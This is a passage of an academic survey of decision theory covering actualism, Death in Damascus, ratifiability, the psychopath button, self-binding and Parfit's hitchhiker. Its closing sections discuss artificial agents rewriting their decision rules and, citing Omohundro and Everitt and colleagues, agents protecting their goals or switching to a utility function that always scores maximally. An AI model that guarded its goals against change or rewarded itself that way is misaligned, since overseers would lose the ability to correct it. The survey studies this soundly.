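White explains the difference by the reasons for choosing the second-best option. The e-mail protects the mother's feelings, and so would a kind phone call. Pierre's popularity was a reason to betray his friend from the start, but his duty of loyalty outweighed it. White proposes an anti-opportunism constraint. An agent who chooses a second-best option because she expects to fail at the best one must be able to justify her choice without appealing to reasons that the best option would have required her to set aside.

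Under this constraint, Procrastinate may decline so that the book gets a decent review. He may not decline in order to avoid a tedious phone call with the editor, since he would have had to sit through that call to accept and write the review. The constraint also applies to the man with the wine cellar, who saw no point in giving up tonight's bottle because he would drink tomorrow anyway. He can't count the pleasure of tonight's bottle as a reason to drink it, because he would have to give up that pleasure to stop drinking.

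This partly answers the charge that actualists excuse foreseeable wrongdoing, because agents are no longer permitted to benefit from their own unreliability. It doesn't help with the murderer who could kill one person today to save the ten he would kill tomorrow, because saving lives doesn't compete with the best course, which is to kill nobody. The constraint also has an implication that consequentialists may reject. White accepts that if Pierre is going to betray his friend anyway, it would be better for some good to come of it, but denies that Pierre may act for that reason.

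White is less sure about Patty, who is trying to give up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet because she will probably start again, and keeping it would then save her $10. Keeping the packet is compatible with giving up, so it doesn't violate the constraint, but it makes her more likely to fail. White suspects that someone with a difficult aim should first look for the plan with the best hope of success, and only then try to limit the damage from failure.

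### Options as present decisions

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, rejects the assumption in the debate so far that Procrastinate might choose "accept and write" today. He argues that an agent's options are all and only the decisions she can make now. He reasons that advice for someone who is uncertain about the world should depend on her own view of it. He therefore requires that she can take each of her options, that she believes she can, and that her beliefs and desires determine what her options are.

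Wolfgang Schwarz quotes an example of Hedden's in which Jane comes to a fast-flowing creek. She is able to wade across, and that would be her best result, but she seriously doubts that she can. Suppose wading across is worth 10, falling in is worth −20 and looking for an easier crossing is worth 6. If she thinks a decision to wade would succeed with probability 0.4, its expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8. She should look for an easier crossing, even though she is able to wade.

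Doubts about self-control work the same way as doubts about the current. If Procrastinate thinks that deciding to accept and write has only a 0.1 chance of producing a review, that decision is worth 1, and he should decide to decline. If he thinks the chance is 0.8, the decision is worth 8, and he should make it. Writing the review next month isn't one of his present options, so he has no obligation to write it that could conflict with what he should decide now. This resembles securitism, but the verdict depends on how strong Procrastinate believes his resolve is, not on its actual strength.

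Hedden's requirements can conflict. A hidden neuroscientist might be ready to block a decision without having changed anything in the agent's mind. The agent would be unable to make the decision, even though her beliefs and desires would be the same as if the neuroscientist were absent. So her mental state can't always determine which decisions she can make.

Hedden's proposal belongs to a broader view that rationality applies only to an agent at a moment. On this view, a sequence of acts is never an option, so it can't be irrational as a sequence. But some sequences commonly seem foolish even when each act makes sense at the time. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, describes someone who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and then another nickel to swap back. Each trade may suit her preferences at the time, yet the pair looks foolish. Doody suggests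 this is because people want to be able to tell flattering and believable stories about themselves, and the two trades spoil her story.

On this broader view, an agent treats her later preferences like any other uncertain fact. In another of Doody's examples, a contestant is shown two boxes, one containing a skiing holiday and the other a beach holiday. She puts a $50 voucher in one box and then chooses which box to keep. She prefers the beach now, but her preference may change before she chooses. If p is her probability that it will change, and she will take whichever holiday she then prefers, the voucher is worth $50 × (1 − p) to her in the beach box and $50 × p in the skiing box. She should put it in the beach box if p is less than one half, just as she would if a die decided which box she kept.

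Hedden also counts the good and bad effects of a decision itself, which matters for the toxin puzzle. If the agent can decide at midnight to drink the toxin, that decision wins her a million dollars, so she should make it. In the afternoon she has new options, and she should decide not to drink. Hedden can accept both verdicts because he doesn't assess the two decisions as a single plan. But deciding to drink is an option only if she is able to do so, and at midnight she can already predict what she will decide in the afternoon.

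## What if making a choice changes which choice looks best?

Procrastinate could predict that he would be lazy next month, and his prediction stayed the same while he decided how to answer the editor. In other problems, leaning towards an option gives the agent evidence against it, so her deliberation keeps changing what she should do. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the standard example in 1978, in the paper that introduced causal decision theory.

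### Death in Damascus

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, quotes a story from Gibbard and Harper. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees overnight to Aleppo, where Death finds him, having expected all along to meet him there. They turn this into a decision problem by adding that Death works from an appointment book, which names a city and a time. The man dies if and only if he is in the city the book names. The entry was made weeks ago from highly reliable predictions of where he will be, and he knows all of this.

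Suppose the predictions are perfect, and that survival is worth 100 and death 0. Let p be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. Since the book matches what he will do, p is also his credence that it names Aleppo. Causal decision theory holds the book's entry fixed. Going to Aleppo saves him if the book names Damascus, so it is worth 100(1 − p). Staying in Damascus saves him if the book names Aleppo, so it is worth 100p. The more he expects to go, the better staying looks, and vice versa. The two options are worth the same when p = 0.5.

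If the journey to Aleppo lowers his payoff by 10, the point at which the two cities are equally good shifts to p = 0.45. Aleppo is then worth 100(1 − p) − 10 and the other city is worth 100p, both of which equal 45.

| Credence in going to Aleppo | Aleppo, free journey | Aleppo, journey costs 10 | Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 55 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | −10 | 100 |

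An intention to go to Aleppo is self-undermining, because forming it gives the man a reason to stay. The intention to drink the toxin is also self-undermining, but the person with the vial can intend not to drink without the same problem. For the man in Damascus, intending either option is self-undermining. His position resembles the rule "do X if and only if I do not intend X", which only an intention with the value 1/2 could satisfy. A credence can have that value, however, so his deliberation could settle there.

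### Choices that confirm themselves

Choosing an option can bring bad news without making the option look worse than the alternatives. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist who grows confident that she will take both boxes also grows confident that the opaque box is empty. As Armendt notes, this doesn't make taking one box look better to her.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses a variant of the smoking case in which the lesion that causes cancer also affects which decision rule people follow. If someone who enjoys smoking decides to smoke, her decision is evidence that she has the lesion. According to the paper, this is no better a reason to abstain than in the ordinary smoking case, because smoking is equally pleasant with or without the lesion. The man in Damascus, by contrast, learns something about which city is safer.

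Some choices become more attractive as the agent leans towards them. Suppose a benefactor who predicts as well as Death does has left 100 in whichever city he expects the man to be in. If the man believes with probability p that he will go to Aleppo, then Aleppo is worth 100p to him and Damascus is worth 100(1 − p). This problem has three fixed points. At p = 1 he is certain that he will go and at p = 0 he is certain that he will stay, and in each case the choice he is certain of is best. At p = 0.5 the cities are worth the same, but any lean towards one makes it the better choice, which gives him reason to lean further. The fixed points at 0 and 1 are therefore stable, and the one at 0.5 is unstable. In Death in Damascus, 0.5 is the only fixed point, and it is stable because any lean towards one city makes the other look better, which gives him reason to lean back.

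Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, examine theories that imply what they call Decision Dependence, the claim that what a person ought to do at a given time sometimes depends on what she believes she will do then. They use "ought" relative to the person's own view of the world, so a hungry guest ought to eat a delicious-looking hors d'oeuvre even if, unknown to her, it carries botulism.

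Causal decision theory implies Decision Dependence in both kinds of case. Two men could agree about Death, the book and the value of survival, while one initially expects to stay in Damascus and the other expects to go to Aleppo. Because of that difference alone, the theory would recommend Aleppo to the first and Damascus to the second.

This is most awkward in a self-reinforcing case with unequal prizes. Suppose the benefactor leaves 100 in Aleppo if he expects the man to go there, but only 10 in Damascus if he expects the man to stay. If p is the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo, then Aleppo is worth 100p and Damascus 10(1 − p), so Damascus is better whenever p is below 1/11. A man who is certain that he will stay should therefore stay and collect 10, although everyone who goes to Aleppo collects 100. Causalists can correctly reply that if he is right about himself, nothing is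 waiting for him in Aleppo. But a man who wants advice about where to go gets little help from a theory on which he should do what he already expects to do.

### Ratifiable options

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for options of this kind, called ratifiability. In Schwarz's formulation, an option is ratifiable if it maximises expected utility on the supposition that the agent chooses it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes ratifiability as an equilibrium concept that Jeffrey brought into the theory of individual choice in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. Jeffrey wanted to avoid causal notions, but in the early 1980s many causal decision theorists added the test to their own theory.

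The test gives different results in the cases so far:

- **Newcomb's problem.** Only taking both boxes is ratifiable. If the agent supposes that she takes one box, she should expect the million to be there, and then taking both would get her $1,000 more.
- **The benefactor.** Both cities are ratifiable, even when the prizes are 100 and 10.
- **Death in Damascus.** Neither city is ratifiable, with or without the cost of the journey.

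The test settles Newcomb's problem, but it allows too many acts in the benefactor's case and none in Death's. For problems with several stable states, Schwarz considers accepting all of them, only those an agent could reach by deliberating, or only the best by some measure. He prefers the last, which would presumably have the man go to Aleppo for the 100. When no act is ratifiable, he thinks the agent should be in a stable state of indecision, in which she doesn't prefer any option to remaining undecided in just that way. But Schwarz also finds problems that have no ratifiable act and no stable state of indecision, and he is not sure what to say about them.

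Harper suggested that the man in Damascus should let a coin choose. A 50–50 mixture of the two cities is ratifiable, although neither city is on its own. If he supposes that he will toss a fair coin whose result Death couldn't foresee, he gives each city an even chance of being in the book. Staying, going and tossing are then all worth 50, so no option is better than tossing. The philosopher Paul Weirich described a version of the case in which the coin doesn't help, because Death would know about the toss and come looking for the man wherever he was. Armendt cautions more generally that giving the agent an extra option changes the problem and may leave the original one unsolved.

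### Deliberation as a process

Brian Skyrms proposed following the agent's deliberation step by step. At each step, the man calculates the value of each city from his current credences. He then raises his credence that he will go to the city that looks better, adjusts his credence about the book to match, and recalculates the values. Skyrms says such a process "seeks the good" if it raises the probability of an act only when that act looks better than the status quo, meaning what the agent currently expects to get overall.

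In a simple example with invented numbers, the man subtracts the value of Damascus from the value of Aleppo at each step, multiplies the result by 0.002, and adds it to p. If he starts at p = 0.7, Aleppo is worth 30 and Damascus 70, so p falls by 0.08 to 0.62. Aleppo is now worth 38 and Damascus 62, so p falls to 0.572, and after another step to about 0.543. It keeps getting closer to 0.5, where the two values are equal and he has no reason to change p.

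He won't settle if he reacts too strongly. With a multiplier of 0.01 instead of 0.002, he goes from 0.7 to 0.3, back to 0.7, and so on forever. According to Armendt, a process that seeks the good always reaches equilibrium in this problem if it runs continuously. One that runs in separate steps may swing back and forth, but it will also settle if, for example, the agent's adjustments shrink over time.

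Philosophers who accept this picture disagree about whether the man has to reach the equilibrium before he acts. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. If the man sets off for Aleppo because he currently thinks he will stay, he can foresee that he will wish he had stayed. Arntzenius concludes that a rational person is always at the equilibrium, and he uses the step-by-step process only to show that an equilibrium exists.

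James Joyce reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that, before deciding, an agent must use any relevant information she can get without giving anything up. As he deliberates, the man keeps learning about what he is likely to do, and therefore about the book, until he reaches the balance.

Armendt thinks causal decision theory needs neither requirement. In his view, the theory gives the right assessment at every moment, relative to what the agent then believes. Deliberation takes time and effort, so it may be sensible to stop early. If the man still thinks the book probably names Damascus when the last caravan is leaving, he can reasonably join it.

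All three agree that the options are equally good at the balance, so the agent has to break a tie. Armendt therefore advises that an agent who recognises this kind of problem can "just pick", without working out where the balance lies. This is useful advice because few people could work that out for a complicated problem.

A balanced credence is thus a poor guide to choosing a city. When the journey costs 10, the man's credence of 0.45 in going to Aleppo is stable because both cities then look equally good to him. Staying in Damascus would save him the cost of the journey, but he also thinks Damascus is more dangerous, with a 0.55 chance of being in the book, and the extra danger exactly cancels the saving.

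Arntzenius counts acting with a credence of 0.45 in going to one city and 0.55 in going to the other as performing a mixed act with those proportions. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that in many cases this proposal depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively defends Joyce's approach.

### The psychopath button

The advice to "just pick" is easy to accept when the options are as similar as two cities. The options are much less symmetrical in the psychopath button case, which Andy Egan published in 2007 as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

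Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, puts numbers on a science-fiction version. Lil has a button that permanently deactivates all androids. Ridding the world of them is worth 5 to her and her own death is worth −100. She thinks that she is human, with a credence of 0.99, but she also knows that humans rarely press such buttons and that androids, which have subconscious self-destructive tendencies, often do. Refraining is worth 0. Pressing doesn't affect whether she is an android, so the causal calculation uses her present credence:

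0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × (−95) = 4.

According to the theory, it seems she should press. But if she decides to press, her credence that she is an android rises to 0.99, and pressing is then worth −94. Egan argues that it is irrational to choose an option that you confidently expect to cause a worse outcome than the alternative, and most people share his intuition that pressing is irrational.

Armendt answers with another of Egan's cases. Mary is wondering whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. She is a good shot, but a brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim. Suppose she first thinks she would hit with probability 0.8, so shooting is worth 6. Once she leans towards shooting, she suspects that she has the lesion, the probability falls to 0.2, and shooting is worth −6. At that point, causal decision theory favours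 not shooting. Armendt thinks Egan mistakenly treats advice based on Mary's earlier beliefs as the theory's advice after her beliefs have changed. He also thinks the intuition against shooting comes from stopping the deliberation at an arbitrary point. If Mary then comes to expect that she won't shoot, she again has reason to think she would hit.

Schwarz also denies that the theory leads a rational agent to decide to press the psychopath button. He thinks she should become undecided about pressing and unsure whether she is a psychopath.

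On Bales's numbers, pressing and refraining look equally good to Lil when her credence that she is an android is 0.05. Suppose that this credence would be 0.99 if she were certain she would press and 0.01 if she were certain she would refrain, and that it varies linearly in between. The options are then tied when she gives pressing a probability of about 0.04. A perfectly deliberating Lil is therefore about 96% confident that she will refrain, which is close to what Egan wanted. But because the options are tied, she may still pick either, and if she picks pressing, she will be almost certain that it is about to kill her. Bales objects that this makes pressing permissible. The objection is a good one, because it is hard to believe that someone in her position may press the button just to break a tie.

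Some causalists resist the intuition. *Smokers and psychos* argues that if causal decision theory is right about Newcomb's problem, it is also right about Egan's cases, and *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also bases its defence on what causalists accept in Newcomb problems. Someone who takes both boxes already disregards her choice as evidence for an empty box, and the same attitude supports disregarding what pressing reveals about the presser. But the cases differ in a way that causalists themselves care about, because an agent who has decided to take both boxes still prefers both to one, whereas Lil prefers refraining once she has decided to press.

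### Can a settled intention survive?

An agent at the balance has not yet decided what to do. If the man in Damascus formed an intention to go to Aleppo, he would normally become confident that he was going, and so would no longer be at the balance. Staying would then look better, so Bratman's linking principle counts against forming that intention. The principle also counts against forming an intention to stay, because going would then look better.

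Bales argues that Lil, at least, can form a lasting intention. He starts from Hedden's view that an agent's options are decisions, and takes deciding to be forming an intention. Following Bratman and Holton, he holds that an intention lasts unless the agent reconsiders and revises it, and that whether she reconsiders depends on her habits. His rule of thumb for rational habits is that she should reconsider if much more seems to be at stake now than when she formed the intention, and should not if much less does. If the stakes are similar, she may do either. For example, a man who decides while sober not to drive home drunk should not reconsider after several beers, when only a minor inconvenience seems to be at stake.

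Suppose Lil intends to press. When she formed this intention, only the benefit of a world without androids was at stake. She now believes she is probably an android, so her life is at stake, and she should reconsider. Keeping the intention is worth −94 and revising it is worth 0, so she revises it and intends to refrain. She then becomes confident again that she is human, and pressing looks attractive. But she formed her new intention when her life seemed to be at stake, and she now stands to gain only 5 by changing her mind, so she doesn't reconsider and doesn't press.

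If Lil can foresee all this, she should intend to refrain from the start. If she intended to press, she would revise that intention and refrain anyway. Suppose revising it lowers her utility by 1. Then intending to press is worth −1 and intending to refrain is worth 0. This is sophisticated choice again, with Lil predicting what she would do with her own intention.

One objection to Bales is that Lil knew from the start how her beliefs would change, and an agent arguably shouldn't reconsider because of changes she has already taken into account. Bales replies with an example adapted from Gauthier. A boy with no interest in girls learns that he will probably become interested in them, and resolves never to date any. A few years later he is attracted to girls, as he foresaw, and it is clearly reasonable for him to reconsider. So foreseen changes can justify reconsidering if the stakes have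 risen enough.

Bales's solution gives the right answer about the button, but it depends on Lil not reconsidering. If she reconsidered after deciding to refrain, the causal calculation would favour pressing, much as Holton's diner loses her defence once she reconsiders the second glass. The solution also requires time between intending and acting. If Lil's finger is already on the button when she decides to press, she may have no time to change her mind, and she has to rely on having foreseen that she would.

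The solution doesn't carry over to the Damascus case. The man's life is at stake both when he forms an intention and when he considers dropping it, so the rule lets him either reconsider or not. He can form a settled intention to stay by picking Damascus and not reopening the question, and he can settle on leaving in the same way. This doesn't settle whether binding himself to one city would help him more.

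### Paying for a coin toss

In 2014, the philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a counterexample to causal decision theory in which the man has a third option. He can pay a small fee to let a coin decide where he goes, and Death can't predict how it will land. This reduces his chance of dying from about 1 to 1/2. If the fee is 1, then judging by what happens to people who make each choice, tossing the coin is worth 49 and choosing a city himself is worth about 0.

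In a post also called *Dicing with death*, Schwarz explains why causal decision theory nevertheless seems to reject the offer. If the man is completely undecided, he thinks he has an even chance of surviving in either city, so each is worth 50, which is more than the coin's 49. If p moves away from 0.5 in either direction, one city becomes worth more than 50, so the coin isn't the best option at any credence.

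In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu (2018) defends causal decision theory against Ahmed's case and points out that the case, like many alleged counterexamples, involves an adversary with fantastic powers of prediction. Ordinary decisions rarely involve one. But causal decision theory is supposed to cover any situation an agent believes she is in, so the oddity of the case is only a reason to be cautious about our intuitions.

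The underlying complaint is that the 50 is an illusion. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues this for a version without the coin, in which fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. On its account, Death will be wherever the agent goes, so she should stay and keep her money. A causal reasoner who expects to stay will instead want to pay for the journey, as though Death could foresee everything about her except her final decision. Causalists answer that Death's book already names a city and that the agent would survive if she went to the other one. Both sides are right about the facts, but they disagree about whether she may count on a chance of survival when she knows that nobody in her position ever survives.

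Evidential decision theory also favours staying when the journey has a cost, and paying for the coin when one is available. Some philosophers have hoped that deliberation would make the evidential and causal theories agree, because an agent who knows her own inclinations well enough may learn nothing more from her act. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) examines Simon Huttegger's version of this idea, which builds on Skyrms's model. This kind of deliberation always leads to the same conclusion in Newcomb's problem, but not in Death in Damascus, where the two theories agree only if we add more questionable assumptions.

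Jack Spencer and Ian Wells raise a related objection using unstable problems that include a safe option. Suppose the man can hide in a monastery, where he is sure to get a result worth 40. The better of the two cities always has an expected value of at least 50 for him, so hiding is never rational according to causal decision theory. Spencer and Wells think it is rational to choose the safe option in such cases.

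Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, replies that the theory recommends the risky option only if the agent is neutral about risk. Suppose the man is cautious and weights survival by the square of its probability, so that an even chance counts as only 0.25. At p = 0.5, each city is then worth 25 to him and he goes to the monastery, as he does at any credence between about 0.37 and 0.63. Outside that range he prefers a city, which fits Solomon's claim that risk aversion can *sometimes* justify playing it safe. Causalists who think risk aversion is irrational can instead explain away the intuition about the safe option in the same way they already explain away risk-averse intuitions in older cases.

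Solomon thinks risk aversion also makes the psychopath button less troubling. If Lil were cautious enough to refrain even when she was 99% confident of being human, refraining would be a stable choice, and she would have no tie to break. But caution gives the man in Damascus no reason to buy Ahmed's coin. When he is undecided, the toss looks exactly as risky to him as choosing a city himself, and he has to pay for it.

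## Would a rational agent bind itself or rewrite its own decision rule?

Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because the Sirens were about to change his preferences. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes someone who needs to bind herself even though her preferences never change and she makes no reasoning mistakes.

### Satan's apple

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all after two minutes. Eve can take any finite number of pieces without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns values to the outcomes. The first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2 to Eve, the second is worth 1/4, and so on, while expulsion is worth −10.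 Taking nothing is worth 0, taking the first ten pieces is worth about 0.999, and taking every piece is worth 1 − 10 = −9.

Suppose Eve believes that her decision about one piece has no influence on her decisions about the others, and Satan offers her the first piece. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave the Garden anyway, so taking the first piece gains her 1/2. If she is going to take only finitely many, she gains 1/2 and can still stay. She should therefore take it in both cases. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with −9, which she could have foreseen before the first offer.

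If Eve had to choose all her pieces at once, she could avoid the disaster by asking for the first million. Adding any piece she left out would still have been better. That would be a decisive objection to her choice if she had finitely many selections to choose from, because the best one couldn't leave out a piece worth adding. But Eve has no best selection, since she can improve any finite one by adding another piece. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she should settle for some very large finite number of pieces.

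This solution fails when the offers come one at a time. Eve can plan to stop after a million pieces, but when the next one arrives, taking it will look better than refusing it, and she has no way to bind herself to the plan. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is then rationally required to take every piece. To make this more plausible, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he serves Eve best by taking piece 37. The same reasoning is correct for every adviser, so they take all the pieces and Eve is expelled from the Garden.

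Eve would be safe if she could bind herself to stop. In their view, agents like her suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". An ordinary resolution, like the diner's decision to stop at one glass, would not be enough, because if Eve still had even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each later piece, she would almost certainly slip infinitely often.

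### Does the inability to bind excuse the theory?

Meacham calls the idea behind this defence the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory of choice if the result arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Agents can bind themselves, in his sense, if they have an extra option at each choice point that leads straight to the outcome of a whole strategy. Willpower wouldn't help Eve in the same way, because if she always does what standard decision theory recommends, she will never carry out a plan that conflicts with it.

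Under the Binding Principle, a great deal of behaviour would not count against a decision theory. Meacham applies the principle to Reed Richter's version of Death in Damascus, in which the man starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each. He has five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns back towards the other, and the same thing happens again. A follower of causal decision theory would wander for four hours, hungry and thirsty, although he could have foreseen that he would end up in one of the cities anyway. If he could bind himself, he would walk straight to one of them. So by the Binding Principle, his wandering is not a fault in the theory.

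The principle also helps evidential decision theory, which is awkward for Arntzenius and his colleagues, who are causal decision theorists. Arntzenius had devised a case in which followers of the evidential theory end up poorer. The Yankees have a 0.9 chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the gambler whether she will win it. The evidential theory favours the Red Sox either way, because a winning bet on them gains more and a losing bet on them loses less. A gambler who follows it always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A causal decision theorist ignores the predictor, always bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

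An evidential theorist who could bind herself before hearing the predictions would also back the Yankees, so under the Binding Principle the case doesn't count against evidential theory. Newcomb's problem still counts against causal theory, because if the prediction was made before the agent was born, binding herself could never have helped. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore gives up one reply to the complaint that causal theorists end up poorer.

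Meacham's own, simpler objection to the principle is that an agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem. Telling Eve that she would be fine if she could bind herself is like telling the man in Damascus that he would be fine if he had a coin that Death couldn't predict. Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against a rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. But this principle doesn't protect the standard theories, because he can construct a rule that lets Eve stay in the Garden without binding herself.

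Under his "cohesive" rule, an agent does now what she would have bound herself to do at the start. A strategy S states what to do in every possible decision problem, including what to do after learning various things. Its cohesive expected utility is

CoEU(S) = the sum, over every possible world w, of ic(w if S) × iu(w),

where ic stands for the agent's initial credences and iu for her initial utilities. She finds a strategy with the highest value and does whatever it prescribes for her present situation. Unlike a resolute chooser, she doesn't need to have made a plan earlier. Eve has no best strategy, so Meacham lets her follow any that comes close enough to the upper limit of 1, such as taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping.

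The rule permits Eve to stop but doesn't require her to. Whichever piece she is considering, some good strategy includes it, so she could keep switching strategies and still take them all. Meacham also admits that the rule has odd results. An alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar would do best to go there and not drink, so under the rule she should go even if she expects to drink. Possibilists face the same problem in the case of Professor Procrastinate. The rule also relies on initial credences, which Meacham would prefer to understand as the credences an agent ought to have with no evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether everyone ought to have the same ones.

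### Parfit's hitchhiker

Eve's problem needs an infinite apple, but Derek Parfit described a finite case in which binding would also help. *Functional Decision Theory* gives a version with numbers. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take him to the city if he agrees to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She cannot enforce the agreement, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. His life is worth 1,000,000 to him. Suppose she rescues him if and only if she judges that he will pay.

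| Man's policy | Driver judges correctly (0.99) | Driver misjudges (0.01) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in the city | 999,000 | 0 | 989,010 |
| Don't pay | 0 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Paying is the better policy by 979,010. It remains better even if the driver's judgement is only slightly more accurate than chance, as long as she is right with a probability above about 0.50025.

Once the man reaches the city, his life is no longer at stake. Paying has a subsequent payoff of −1,000 and keeping the money has one of 0, so causal and evidential decision theory agree that he should keep it. If he can foresee this in the desert, he cannot sincerely say that he will pay, and the driver will probably leave him there. His position is much like that of the person with the vial, with the driver in place of the billionaire's scanner. According to Gauthier's test, he should pay, because he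 is far better off than if he had given no assurance.

Many people agree that the hitchhiker should pay, but they may be thinking of gratitude or honesty. Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem removes those considerations. Both boxes are transparent. One holds $1,000, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The payoffs have the same structure as the hitchhiker's, yet the most common view is that someone who sees two full boxes should take both. *Functional Decision Theory* suggests that the difference may come from how the stories are told. But moral reasons may instead explain why people want the hitchhiker to pay, in which case his story gives less support to any theory about pursuing one's own aims.

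### Rules that recommend their own replacement

A causal decision theorist who expected to meet the driver would want to become someone who pays. Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision rule is itself a decision problem, so we can ask whether a rule recommends its own adoption. Meacham asks this only about agents who expect to respond properly to evidence, keep the same preferences and stick to their rule. Even for these agents, neither standard theory always recommends itself.

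*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) gives an example in which an agent that follows evidential decision theory loses money. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. He demands $100 million if there is no scandal and he predicts that the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. The agent knows all this. Once the demand arrives, paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, so evidential decision theory favours paying.

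But an agent that pays loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, for an expected loss of $100.2 million. An agent that refuses has an expected loss of $0.6 million. A causal decision theorist refuses, because paying cannot prevent a scandal.

Copies pose a problem for the causal theory, because an agent can have reason to rewrite itself before it is copied but not after. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Suppose a causal agent learns that someone will copy it and have it play against the copy. The agent knows that the copy will inherit any change it makes beforehand, so it should rewrite itself to cooperate and get 2 instead of 1. If it hasn't done so by the time it is copied,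 it regards the other player's choice as beyond its influence. Defecting then looks better by 1 whatever the other player does, so the agent no longer wants to rewrite itself, even though the copy is certain to make the same choice.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a causal agent that can rewrite itself at a certain moment will adopt a rule that takes account of copies and predictions made after that moment, because the rewrite can influence them. The new rule will still ignore any connection between the agent's choices and earlier predictions. The agent will therefore pay a driver who reads its mind a week after the rewrite, but will take both boxes if a predictor studied it a week before.

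A blackmailer can exploit a causal agent even if the agent can rewrite itself. Suppose he can plant a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will plant it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. If he is about to steal the agent's code, the agent will first rewrite itself to refuse, and he will leave it alone. But if he already has the original code, he can use it to predict everything the agent will do, including whether it will rewrite itself. The agent regards that prediction as settled. If it is certain that he will blackmail it in any case, it keeps its willingness to pay, because refusing would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even spend $49 million to avoid the change that would have protected it.

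Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a correct rule can recommend its own replacement. Parfit's robber case makes this position easier to understand, since there it is rational to take a drug that makes one irrational. Any rule would also recommend its own replacement if someone punished people just for following it. The hitchhiker's case is more troubling, because the driver cares only about whether he will pay, not which theory he believes.

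### When an agent keeps its goals

An agent that can rewrite its decision rule may also be able to rewrite its goals. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend to protect their goals, because a system is more likely to achieve a goal if its later self still pursues it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves when this argument works and when it fails.

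In their model, the agent chooses two things at each step: an outward act, and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The weight of future utility shrinks by the same proportion with each step, which is the kind of discounting that Strotz showed to be free of inconsistency. They compare three agents:

- **The hedonistic agent** judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
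- **The ignorant agent** judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever changes it makes to itself.
- **The realistic agent** judges the future by its present utility function and predicts how its altered self would act.

Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that discovers a command for changing its utility function to one that always gives the maximum score of 1. Suppose that serious play earns an average of 0.6 per step by its present utility function, and that after the change the program would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 by that function. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, a constant score per step adds up to ten times that score.

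| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of changing its utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The theorems show that a hedonistic agent can always do best, by its own measure, by switching to a utility function that gives everything the maximum score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it modifies itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent may adopt new policies, but in every situation it actually reaches, they will serve its original utility function as well as its first policy would have. This last result goes beyond earlier work by Bill Hibbard, who showed that an agent could behave optimally without modifying itself, but not that all optimal behaviour is safe in this way.

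This seems to conflict with the finding that a causal agent would replace its own decision rule. But Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes may depend on its outward acts but not on its internal changes, so nobody in the model can read its mind or its code. The driver and the blackmailer break that assumption because they respond to the agent's internal workings. When others do this, even a realistic agent may gain by changing those workings, as MacIntosh's nuclear leader does when she comes to want retaliation.

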